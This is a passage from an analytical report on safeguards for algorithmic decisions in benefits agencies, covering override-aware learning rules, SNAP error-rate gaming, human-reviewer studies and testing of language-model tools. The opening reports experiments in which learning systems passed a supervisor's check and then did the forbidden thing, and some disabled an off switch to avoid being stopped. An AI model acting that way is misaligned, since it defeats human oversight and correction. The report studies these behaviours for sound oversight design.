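For each rule, all 100 training runs gave the same result. The evolution strategy received the most reward because its policy passed the check and then did what the check was meant to prevent. Q-learning received the least, but Langlois and Everitt argue that it may be the better choice because the supervisor catches it every time and can see that the reward is flawed.

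Two other tests showed a drawback of ignoring overrides. In the first, a supervisor could stop the system unless the system first disabled an off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two rules disabled it. In the second, the system could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. The two rules that disabled the off switch avoided the whisky, but Q-learning and virtual Sarsa picked it up because they treated the random moves like any other override and learned nothing from them.

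Suppose the example office used a learning system to select claims, and officials blocked 300 reviews a year because the claimants were in hospital. If the system ignored these overrides, officials would have to keep blocking such reviews every year. A system that adapted to them might stop proposing the reviews, but it might also start leaving hospital stays out of its summaries because officials then block fewer reviews.

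A designer can sometimes avoid this choice by deciding which interventions the system should learn from. If the system records its own proposal together with what followed, it treats the intervention as part of its environment and learns from it. Langlois and Everitt note that this method works only if the intervention depends only on the situation and the action proposed there. It would not work for the supervisor in their experiment, who looked at what the system would do in another situation.

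These proofs cover simple learners that store a separate value for each pair of situation and action, and try every pair repeatedly. Most government scores learn from labelled cases instead, so the choice of label matters most. If an agency trains a score on final decisions, the score adapts to every override. The agency can avoid this by training the score on the findings of independent reviewers who cannot see the override.

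Overrides can also disturb a system that has stopped learning. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones whose software keeps a running memory of the flight. When a pilot or safety system took over briefly, the memory filled with the results of manoeuvres the software had not chosen, and the drone was more likely to crash after the software regained control. The best redesign, which tells the software about interruptions, cut these collisions by 74%. Software that handles a benefit claim over several weeks may need a similar record of when an official stepped in.

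### Food aid and the reported error rate

Organisations respond to penalties too, and they have more ways to respond than software does. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps poor households in the United States buy food. States run it, and the federal government judges them by an error rate, the share of benefit money they pay wrongly. According to testimony to the Senate Agriculture Committee, each state reviews a random sample of the households that receive SNAP, federal staff check some of those reviews, and the government calculates the state's rate from both sets of findings.

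This is close to the random audit that the example office uses, except that the results had financial consequences. For years the government paid bonuses to the states with the lowest and most improved error rates, and it could fine states whose rates were high and not improving. The people who measured the errors worked for the organisation that could lose a bonus or be fined because of them.

Virginia's social services department hired a consultant in 2010 to reduce its error rate. In a settlement described by the Department of Justice (2021), the state admitted that it had trained reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to look for a reason to drop the case from the sample. Virginia agreed to pay about $7.1 million.

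Wisconsin also settled. According to the US Department of Agriculture's inspector general (USDA OIG, 2021), the state gave cases with errors extra scrutiny in the hope of overturning or dropping them, and omitted verifying information from the documents it gave federal officials. It received unearned bonuses for 2009, 2010 and 2011. Texas, Alaska, Louisiana and the consultant settled as well, and the Department of Justice puts the total recovered at over $36 million.

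Small changes to a sample can greatly change the measured error rate. If a state finds errors in 60 of 1,000 equal payments, its error rate is 6%. If reviewers then persuade themselves that 15 of those 60 payments were correct, and drop another ten of the 60 from the sample, the rate falls to 35 / 990, or 3.5%, although every household received the same money as before.

Rechecking only the reported errors distorts the error rate even when the reviewers are honest. Suppose 60 of the 1,000 payments are wrong, and a first check misses six of those and wrongly finds errors in nine correct ones. A perfect second check of the 63 reported errors removes the nine false ones but cannot find the six that the first check missed, so the state reports 5.4% instead of 6%. This is why the second expert in the example office's audit also checks some claims that passed.

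USDA OIG's *FNS Quality Control Process for SNAP Error Rate* (2015) examined eight states and concluded that all eight had weakened their quality control by using consultants or committees to review errors. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency in charge of SNAP, objected to parts of the audit but agreed to act on ten of its recommendations.

The official error rate for SNAP payments had looked good, at 3.66% for 2014, made up of 2.96% in overpayments and 0.69% in underpayments (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The government then checked how states produced their figures. The USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Payment Error Rates* reports data quality problems in 42 of 53 state agencies, which left the government unable to calculate a national rate for 2015. These problems do not prove that all 42 agencies cheated.

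Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018 but has since made high error rates much more expensive for states. Until now the federal government has paid for all SNAP benefits, but the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, as enacted, requires states with high error rates to pay a share from October 2027.

| State's error rate | Share of benefits the state pays |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | None |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
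| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

A state that pays out $1 billion in benefits a year would save $50 million by lowering its rate from 6.1% to 5.9%. In a sample of 1,000 equal payments, the difference is two cases. The standard error of the rate in such a sample is about 0.75 percentage points, so chance alone could easily put a state on the wrong side of the threshold. Officials now have a far stronger motive to find a reason to drop two cases than Virginia's reviewers had.

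A state can also lower its error rate without misreporting anything. The reviews sample households that receive SNAP, so a family that the state wrongly turned away cannot count as an error. People with irregular earnings are harder to pay correctly. If a state asks them for so many documents that some give up, its error rate may fall while fewer eligible people get benefits. The law also gives states a good reason to fix their software and train their staff, and it is too early to know which response will be more common.

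### Testing the remedies

The most useful protection is a measure that nobody uses for training, rewards or bonuses. The example office could count wrongful reviews through its random audit and keep the results from the score's developers. In the complaints example, this count would rise from 7,000 to 7,400 as complaints fell. A sample of 500 flagged claims would be too small to show this increase, because the share of correct claims would rise from 70% to 74%, a difference of about two standard errors. But the office reviews all its flagged claims, so it could use the full count, as long as independent experts checked enough of the reviewers' findings.

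A separate measure loses its value if people repeatedly use it to choose between versions. Suppose a supplier submits 20 equally good versions and the office keeps the one with the best audit result. Chance alone will make that version look, on average, nearly two standard errors better than it is. The office should therefore tell the supplier only whether a version passed, limit the number of attempts, and draw a new sample for each.

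Averages would also miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. If a system treated 2% of claimants badly, an audit of 500 people would include about ten of them, too few to noticeably change the overall result. Someone has to read individual files, especially those of people who are unlikely to complain.

Separating the monitoring team from the training team removes one conflict of interest, but a form of separation was not enough in SNAP. Federal staff checked the states' reviews, but they started from samples and documents that the states controlled. A monitoring team needs to draw its own sample and get records directly from their source. It also needs access to the training data. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the one team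 without them failed.

The monitors also need the power to stop a release. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, but the company gave more weight to the results of user trials. It has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good. This change is sensible, but it depends on managers accepting a delay because a few people have a vague worry.

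Learning rules that ignore overrides are a narrower remedy, suited to a system that learns by reinforcement and has a supervisor who can keep intervening. They don't change the incentives of the people around the system. If the office pays its supplier for each recommendation that officials accept, the supplier has a reason to build a system that avoids overrides, whatever learning rule it uses. The office also has to collect the reasons for overrides and decide which should lead to changes, because the system will not learn those reasons by itself.

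The last remedy is to treat a change in a penalty as a policy decision. The office would list λ in its launch record, along with the quantity it penalises and the value at which the software would switch policies. The software could adjust λ up to 1.5, but would need the director's approval to go higher. In the example, it would stop raising λ after the third quarter. The director would see that the next step meant finding 400 fewer errors to avoid 250 complaints, and would see who would face review as a result. She could accept the complaints, pay for the phone calls in policy C, or choose policy B and defend it.

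This costs little and makes the trade-off visible, so it seems the best of the four remedies for a benefits office to start with. But the system's behaviour can change even if λ stays the same. Suppose λ is 1 and the caseload changes, so that policy B finds 2,800 errors instead of 2,600. The two policies now tie at a λ of 0.8, so the software switches to B. The office therefore has to repeat the comparison on recent claims, for example at each scheduled update.

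### Correction or drift

One could object that this argument mistakes success for failure, since a safeguard is supposed to change behaviour. If the office penalises complaints and the software starts to avoid them, the software has done what the office asked.

The objection is right that a change in behaviour proves nothing by itself. The test is whether someone with authority understood the trade-off and accepted it. If the director reads that a higher penalty will mean finding 100 fewer errors but sparing 1,000 people a needless review, and approves it, the system's new objective is an authorised correction. It is objective drift if the penalty rises without anyone's approval until the software targets people who are unlikely to complain. Measuring wrongful reviews independently helps to distinguish the two, because a real correction should usually reduce wrongful reviews as well as complaints.

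However, an approved policy is not always better than an unplanned one. A director may knowingly approve a harmful policy, and monitoring for drift will not prevent that, so it is left to courts or voters to deal with. An automatic penalty may also lead the office to an improvement that nobody had planned. The director should then approve the improvement, so that the next version can be compared with an approved reference.

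A case where someone approved the rule but not its result is harder to judge. The director of the example office approved a limit of 200 complaints a year, and of policies A and B, only B meets it. Arguably, she chose B when she set the limit, even though the rising penalty took three quarters to move the software to that policy. But she approved a number of complaints, and she had not been shown that the software would reach it by reviewing people who don't complain. It seems fairer to say that her approval covered only the consequences that the office had shown her or that she could reasonably have foreseen. That gives the office a reason to work out the consequences beforehand, though people could still disagree about what was foreseeable.

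OpenAI's managers likewise approved the new reward signal and the model's release, although the company's published principles discouraged the sycophancy that followed. When an agency relabels a system so that the American rules for high-impact AI no longer apply, it is similarly unclear whether the official who signs is correcting a mistake or escaping a duty. With SNAP, Congress plainly decided that states should pay for errors, but its members would probably disagree about whether it also accepted that some states might lower their error rates by discouraging eligible families.

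## How to keep human reviewers effective

Most safeguards end with an official who reads a file and decides whether to accept the software's recommendation. The official improves the decision only if they can tell when the software is wrong and are free to overrule it.

Suppose software at the example office recommends cutting a claimant's payment because her earnings have doubled. To correct a mistake, the reviewer needs information the software lacks, such as a letter showing the extra money was back pay. The reviewer also needs time to read the letter and the authority to reject the recommendation. The Australian officials whose software cancelled payments automatically lacked this authority in practice.

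Reviewers must also be able to disagree with the system without being penalized. The penalty is often small and unintended. If a reviewer can agree with one click but needs a written explanation and a supervisor's signature to disagree, agreeing is easier, especially when she is busy. The office can reduce this imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where reviewers agreed.

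When a language model selects which case notes a reviewer reads, the reviewer also needs the original file, because she otherwise has no independent way to notice what the model left out. In a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), language models could not correctly identify which case notes contained information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases.

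Even a well-equipped reviewer may follow automated advice without checking it properly, a tendency called automation bias. The reviewer may act on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, or overlook a problem because the software did not flag it.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to disagree with the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities that people have mostly failed to show.

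An official can satisfy a rule that only requires human involvement by approving every recommendation. Allowing officials to override the system does not reliably help either. Judges in several American jurisdictions often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Reviewers are supposed to understand the system for their oversight to count as "meaningful", but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

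Green thinks reviewers miss errors partly because of the task they are given. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the prediction unaided. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green's second objection is that oversight rules make poor systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the department disciplined two of them, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

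He proposes "institutional oversight" instead. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would publish a report showing that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision. If the agency plans to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence from experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report. After launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

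Green would have people decide without the algorithm when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, and would rely mainly on the algorithm when the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. In cases between these, he would include an algorithm only if tests showed that it improved human decisions.

Caputo suggests that agencies improve oversight by randomly auditing officials' responses to AI recommendations, checking how often they override the recommendations and how quickly they approve them. This would make rubber-stamping easier to detect, but it would not give inattentive officials the knowledge to spot errors. Green suggests that American state and federal agencies seek public approval through a process like notice and comment, in which the public responds to a draft rule. This can be slow, and Caputo gives the example of a single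 air-quality standard that took three years to revise.

The most direct reply is that some reviewers do catch errors. Green himself acknowledges one such case, in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In August 2016 the county gave staff on its child welfare hotline software that scored the risk to children named in a call from 1 to 20. Staff decided whether to send someone to investigate. The software labelled some high-risk calls as "mandatory" investigations, but staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

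The county later discovered that a fault had caused some data to be entered wrongly, often as zeros, so staff had seen some incorrect scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017, recalculating the scores and comparing them with what staff had done.

Staff investigated about 45% of referrals both before and after the tool's launch, but their choices followed the risk scores more closely afterwards. They still used their own judgment. When staff saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of referrals whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families with understated scores in that range went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range, which supports the staff's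 judgment.

Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all referrals that carried the mandatory label and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. Except among the highest scores, an overstated score made little difference to how staff treated a referral.

De-Arteaga and her colleagues think several conditions helped staff catch the errors. Staff could hear the call and look up the family's records themselves, so the fault in the score did not affect everything they saw. They had time to do this, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. The study could not test which condition mattered most, because it examined past decisions and the researchers could not vary the conditions. Most of the errors were also small. The study is good evidence that experienced staff with their own information can catch a software fault, but the result could differ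 with a replacement tool or new staff.

### Experiments with caseworkers and benefits officials

Two recent trials tested staff with advice from language models. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits on 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food benefit. These caseworkers help people apply but do not decide claims. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw what looked like chatbot suggestions, which the researchers had written in advance to control how many were wrong.

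| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Better advice made caseworkers more accurate, but individual wrong suggestions made them much less accurate. On the 35 questions used to test this, caseworkers without help were right 38% of the time. A correct suggestion raised this to 73%, and a wrong one lowered it by about 18 percentage points. The drop was largest on easy questions, where a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds.

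An agency that looks only at the average score might approve a chatbot that is usually wrong. A correct suggestion raised the score by 35 points and a wrong one lowered it by 18, so the suggestions would raise the average as long as more than about 34% of them were right (18 / (35 + 18)).

Caseworkers could not tell good advice from bad. The correlation between how accurate they thought the suggestions were and how accurate the suggestions really were was almost zero (0.04). They also ignored a lot of good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the suggestions were always correct. The same group can therefore show both automation bias and undue distrust, and a general instruction to trust the software less would reduce the bias but worsen the distrust.

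In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026), Magesh, Martin and colleagues worked with eight officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. The officials drafted follow-up questions for past claims, with a language model's help in some weeks and without it in others. Six quality reviewers and managers then compared drafts without knowing whether the model had helped.

The tool saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers saw no clear difference in quality. Yet all eight officials found it useful, and half thought it saved time. An agency should therefore not treat staff satisfaction as evidence that people and software work well together.

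The trial also shows how testing can change behaviour. In 56% of comparisons, reviewers preferred the officials' unaided drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent, and in 26% they preferred the originals. The officials may have been more skilled than average, had more time than usual or taken extra care because they were in a trial. This is a problem for Green's proposal, because an experiment before launch could make human reviewers look better than they will be in everyday work with a backlog.

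### Why the results differ

| Setting | What staff could check the advice against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The call and the family's records | Staff resisted many scores that were too low, and fewer that were too high |
| Los Angeles caseworkers | Their own knowledge, since the researchers asked them not to look anything up | Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy |
| Colorado officials | The claim file, without the pressure of a backlog | Staff edited the drafts, and quality did not clearly change |

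The most likely explanation is access to information besides the system's output. In Allegheny, staff could see parts of a family's history that the score did not reflect. In Los Angeles, a caseworker who was unsure of a rule had nothing to check the suggestion against. The Colorado trial did not include deliberately wrong advice, so it cannot show whether this explanation is right.

The type of task may also matter. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where people could in principle work out the answer, such as medical diagnosis, and have mostly found the opposite, a tendency to reject software after seeing it make mistakes, in forecasts of what people will do. Checking a claim for errors is more like diagnosis. A benefits agency therefore has more reason than a bail court to worry that reviewers will agree with the software too often,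 although the Los Angeles results show that it can have both problems.

### How reviewers change over time

Reviewers who were effective at launch may not stay that way. Suppose a review at the example office takes an hour. If flags rise from 10,000 to 15,000 a year and the office hires nobody, each reviewer has 40 minutes per file. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that time pressure can increase reliance on software.

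Skills can fade when people stop practising them, and an office also loses skills when experienced staff leave. If a fifth of reviewers leave each year, only about a third of those who did the job before the software was introduced remain after five years. The office could have every reviewer decide a few files a month without seeing a recommendation. It could also ask reviewers to record a preliminary decision before they see the recommendation, a method that has improved results in some of the experiments Green cites. Both methods take time, which the office should allow for when it plans workloads.

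Evidence is mixed on whether agreeing with an AI system's suggestions becomes a habit. Gosciak and colleagues found that caseworkers who had agreed with more suggestions were more likely to agree with the next one. But agreement did not rise noticeably over the study's 45 questions, so some people may have been more trusting from the start. In Kentucky, judges first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back, according to research cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Staff can also lose interest in a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles in which usage tended to decline. An agency therefore has to watch for both increases and decreases in how much staff rely on a tool.

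### Why an override rate says little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose the example office's software recommends an outcome for each of the 10,000 flagged claims, and reviewers reject 200 of these recommendations, an override rate of 2%. At least three situations could produce this rate.

| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Poor software, inattentive reviewers | Accurate software, random overrides |
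|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 180 | 200 | 4 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 0 | 196 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 800 | 392 |

The same override rate can occur with 40 wrong decisions or 800. Records of individual overrides do not solve this problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that they cannot show whether an official exercised judgment or only completed the required steps.

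Caputo would treat an official who never overrides the software as evidence that oversight has failed. This is reasonable over thousands of cases, but a hundred cases are too few. If a careful reviewer overrides 2% of recommendations, the chance that she overrides none in 100 cases is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Very fast approvals are better evidence, since nobody can read a 20-page file in 15 seconds. But staff who know that managers measure speed can leave a file open without reading it.

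A minimum override rate would be worse. If the office made reviewers override 5% of 10,000 recommendations when only 200 were wrong, at least 300 of those 500 overrides would be mistakes. The office should read files when the override rate changes suddenly, and check separately whether reviewers catch errors.

### A test with planted cases

The office can measure this directly by giving reviewers cases with recommendations that it knows are wrong. Suppose it plants 200 such cases over a year and reviewers catch 150. The catch rate is 75%, with a standard error of

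√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.031

or about three percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 69% and 81%, or 75% give or take 6 points. This assumes that the results are independent of one another. If a few reviewers miss nearly everything, the uncertainty is larger.

Planted cases can measure the performance of the office as a whole, but not of individual reviewers. If 20 reviewers get ten planted cases each, a reviewer who catches 75% in the long run could easily catch as few as five or as many as all ten. Even across all 200 cases, a fall from 75% to 65% the next year would be barely large enough to distinguish from chance.

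The office also has to plant correct recommendations, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Suppose it plants 200 and reviewers wrongly override ten, or 5%. Whether that is a good result depends on how often the software is wrong.

| Of 10,000 recommendations | Software wrong in 2% | Software wrong in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions without review | 200 | 1,000 |
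| Errors that reviewers miss | 50 | 250 |
| Correct recommendations that reviewers spoil | 490 | 450 |
| Wrong decisions with review | 540 | 700 |

With accurate software, these reviewers more than double the number of wrong decisions. They reduce the number only if more than 6.25% of recommendations are wrong. At that rate, the 75% of errors they correct equals the 5% of correct recommendations they overturn. This supports Green's demand for evidence before an agency relies on oversight. But the count treats all mistakes as equal, and an office might accept several small overpayments to avoid leaving one family without rent money.

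The office could reduce mistaken overrides without abandoning review. In the first column, reviewers override the software 640 times, and 490 of those overrides are mistakes. A second official could decide those 640 files again without knowing which answer came from the software. The office should present this as a check on the case, so that it does not become a penalty for disagreeing with the software.

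The result also depends on which errors the office plants. Reviewers will catch an impossible date of birth more often than a misapplied rule about back pay. The office should therefore plant the kinds of error that its appeals and random audits have found. Gosciak and colleagues similarly based their questions on common errors in SNAP cases, and two experts confirmed each answer.

### Keeping planted cases away from real people

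The office should not test reviewers by putting wrong recommendations on live claims. Even if it planned to correct every error they missed, a claimant could lose a week's money or receive a frightening letter before the correction. De-Arteaga and colleagues considered it unethical to run a randomised trial that showed staff wrong scores on real child welfare calls.

A separate test system that contains only closed claims is the safest choice, and the Colorado trial used one. The disadvantage is that reviewers know they are being tested and may take more care. To measure ordinary work, the office can put invented claimants into the normal queue, as follows:

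1. Experts adapt closed claims, remove details that could identify anyone, and agree on the right answer.
2. The office gives each planted claim a marker that reviewers cannot see, and the payment and letter systems refuse to act on any claim with that marker.
3. Phone numbers and addresses on the file lead to the test team, so that a reviewer who makes enquiries does not reach a stranger.
4. Someone outside the review team checks the list of planted claims against each day's decisions and withdraws the finished ones.
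5. The office removes these claims from its published figures and from any data it uses to train software.

The office should first test the blocks on a few claims, because a fault in the marker could send a demand for money to a real address.

Preparing and reviewing the planted cases takes staff time. If two experts spend two hours each on every wrong case, the 200 wrong cases take 800 hours to prepare and another 200 to review. That is a tenth of the 10,000 hours the office spends on reviews each year, not counting the correct cases, which should take less work. Real claimants wait a little longer as a result. A small office could plant fewer cases and pool several years' results, or share cases with similar offices.

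Planting cases also deceives staff. The office can make this fairer by telling reviewers and their union that it plants cases, how many and why, without saying which ones. It should not discipline anyone over a handful of misses, because that is too few to judge a reviewer by and because frightened reviewers may start to override correct recommendations to be safe.

The 50 missed cases are most useful for showing what reviewers lacked. If reviewers missed most of the errors about back pay, the employer's letter may not have been in the file. If they caught 85% of errors in quiet months and 60% in busy ones, they need more time. The director controls the files and the workload, so she should receive the results and be accountable for them.

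## Monitoring decision systems built on language models

A language model that summarises interviews or looks up rules to prepare a file can leave out a fact the reviewer needs. The agency therefore has to check the model's work directly, as well as the reviewer's.

### Where governments use language models

Britain's Home Office uses two language-model tools in asylum cases. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other, a search tool, answers officials' questions from the department's notes on conditions in other countries. Neither tool decides claims. Both use GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critique by the campaign group Open Rights Group. The department fully introduced the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026.

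The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes small pilots from 2024. Officials with AI summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster than a comparison group, and those with an AI search tool saved 37 minutes a case. Checks on a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without each tool. But specialists had read every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the quality finding covers only summaries that had passed this check. The 23-minute saving also excludes the specialists' time. Even after the check, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. One reason may be that the summaries did not show where in the transcript each fact came from.

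The evaluation recommended continuous monitoring in the early stages of any wider use. A year later, a minister told Parliament that the summary tool had become operational on 27 April 2026 and that the department was still setting out how to evaluate it, according to a copy of his answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). He added that officials must read all the evidence before they decide. That is a good safeguard, but it could reduce the time the tool saves, since some of the saving may come from reading less. In another answer published the same day as the first, according to Parallel Parliament, he said the tool was not yet fully operational.

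American agencies also use AI in the steps leading up to a decision, though some of it may not be a language model. In January 2026, Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older people, began a trial in six states called WISeR, in which private companies use AI to help check whether certain treatments, such as knee arthroscopy, meet the coverage rules. Only a licensed clinician may recommend refusing payment, but the clinician may rely on what the software flagged, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials say AI will not replace the people who process claims. Robles (2026), in *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, reports a congresswoman's statement that some staff find the technology produces incorrect information. States that face penalties for errors in SNAP, the food benefit,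 are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026).

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella a minister to keep corruption out of public tenders. But the presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for the "creation and functioning" of the virtual minister, according to Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025). AI World points out that the constitution's rules on appointing ministers do not mention AI ministers.

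Diella's actual work has been much more modest. According to the Albanian Government's profile, Diella is an assistant on the state's online services portal, and by September 2025 it had handled 972,000 interactions and put its digital seal on 36,000 documents. The profile mentions no power over tenders. Euronews Albania's *Rama Clarifies the Role of Virtual Minister Diella* quotes Rama as saying that "Diella does not make decisions". DW also found no evidence of a real decision-making role, and noted that the government had given no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision.

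The government still plans to use AI in procurement. An undated notice, the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the economy minister's target as autumn of the following year. In November 2026 Diella presented a new system of centralised purchasing in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). AI will analyse risk and prepare documents in that system, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports Rama's promise that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand. If officials routinely reject bidders that the software labels risky, the label in effect decides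 the tender. A losing bidder can check whether this happened only if the government records what the software produced and who relied on it.

### How a language model differs from a risk score

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so two runs on the same file can end in different recommendations. Its behaviour also depends on the agency's standing instructions. If the agency tells the model to be brief, for example, it may leave out an injury that the applicant mentioned late in an interview. Open Rights Group warns that subtle changes in instructions can produce very different outputs, and objects that the Home Office will not disclose the instructions it uses for summaries.

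Changes to reference documents and tools can affect a system's answers too. If officials revise a country note, the Home Office's search tool may give a different answer even though the model is the same. The supplier can also change the model, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew.

The developers of a simple risk score can list how many points each answer adds. A language model can write a reason for its recommendation, but it generates both the same way, and the reason may not describe what produced the recommendation. A claimant who appeals will respond to the reason in her notice, so whether that reason is accurate matters in law as well as in testing.

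### Fixing the version and keeping a log

The office should give one version number to the whole combination of model, instructions, settings, reference documents and tools, and change the number whenever staff change any of these. The contract should let the office choose a dated version of the model. It should also require the supplier to give notice of any replacement and keep the old version available until the office has tested the new one. Suppliers eventually retire old versions, so fixing the version gives the office time to test a replacement, but the office must still test it. If a supplier refuses to fix the version, the office can run a few dozen settled cases through the system every morning to look for unannounced changes.

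The log records each document and instruction given to the model, each tool call and its result, the output, and what the official did with it. The Home Office already logs the questions that officials put to its search tool. Solozobov proposes a standard record with six parts: the context of the decision, its logic, the links to other systems, evidence of its quality, any human override, and its timing. He distinguishes being able to replay a decision from being able to judge it. For example, a log might show that the model read an employer's letter and recommended a cut. To judge that recommendation, the office would also need to know that a second letter had arrived but never reached the model.

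By his analysis, a fixed-rule system can fully supply five of the six parts, and a system of agents can supply none. Agents split a task among several programs, sometimes at different companies, so the evidence is scattered and nobody is clearly responsible for the decision. His finding of zero is not based on measurements of working systems, and an office that kept all its agents' actions in a single log could probably do better. However, Rao and colleagues list logging across distributed infrastructure as an unsolved problem in monitoring.

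### Rerunning settled cases

Suppose the example office adds a language model that reads the 10,000 flagged files and recommends whether to pay each claim as it stands or change the payment. The office keeps 500 settled cases for which two experts have agreed on the right answer. Before any change to the system, it runs the old and new versions on all 500 cases.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
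|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 450 | 20 | 470 |
| Old version wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 470 | 30 | 500 |

Both versions are right in 94% of cases, so comparing only their accuracy would show no difference. But their recommendations differ in 40 cases, or 8%. If the settled cases are typical, about 800 people a year would get a different recommendation, and for half of them it would change from right to wrong.

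The equal totals do not even prove that the versions are equally accurate. The standard error of the difference is

√(20 + 20) / 500 ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points, so the new version could plausibly be about 2.5 points better or worse than the old one.

Staff should read all 40 files. Suppose 12 of the 20 new errors affect disabled claimants, who make up a quarter of flagged claims. If errors fell at random, a group that size would have 12 or more of them in only about one test in a thousand, so the office should not release the version until it knows the cause. Staff may find the cause in the files, such as a tendency to overlook handwritten letters.

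Some of the 40 changes may have nothing to do with the update. The office checks this by running the old version twice on the same cases. If the two runs give different decisions in 35 cases, the update has changed little, and the larger problem is that the model was already inconsistent.

The office should rerun the settled cases whenever it edits the instructions or adds a tool, as well as when the supplier changes the model. It also has to keep these cases away from the supplier, as with any test claims.

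### Repeating a case and changing its details

To measure consistency, the office runs each file many times with nothing changed. Suppose 450 of the 500 files always get the same recommendation, and the other 50 get each of two recommendations half the time. Any two runs will disagree on about 25 files, or 5%, but the inconsistency affects one claimant in ten. Among 10,000 flagged claims, 1,000 people would get a recommendation that depends on chance.

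A few runs can miss milder inconsistency. If the model gives one answer 90% of the time, ten runs will all agree about 35% of the time, and 30 runs about 4% of the time. The office can do the long test on settled cases and run each live file three times, which would expose three quarters of the files on which the model is equally likely to give either answer. It should send any file on which the runs disagree to an official without a recommendation. Taking the majority answer instead would make the results steadier, but it would hide from the official that the case was close. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that always makes the same mistake would pass this test.

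Next, the office changes details that should make no difference, such as the claimant's name or the order of the documents. Suppose it runs 400 closed files through the model twice, once with a name common in the majority population and once with a name common in a minority. In 24 files, the model recommends changing the payment only under the minority name, and in 8 only under the majority name. Ordinary variation between runs would also produce some disagreements, but they should split about evenly. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

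A model could pass this test and still discriminate, because other details, such as the neighbourhood, can stand in for a group. So the office also needs results from live claims, broken down by group. Someone with legal knowledge has to choose the details to test, because a fact like age may seem irrelevant but affect entitlement.

The office can use the same method to test a reason the model gives. If the model recommends a cut because a claimant's earnings doubled, the office can restore the old earnings in a copy of the file and run the model again. If it still recommends the cut, either the file contains another good ground or the stated reason was not the one that mattered. An official should find out which before the office sends the notice.

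### Limits on an agent's authority

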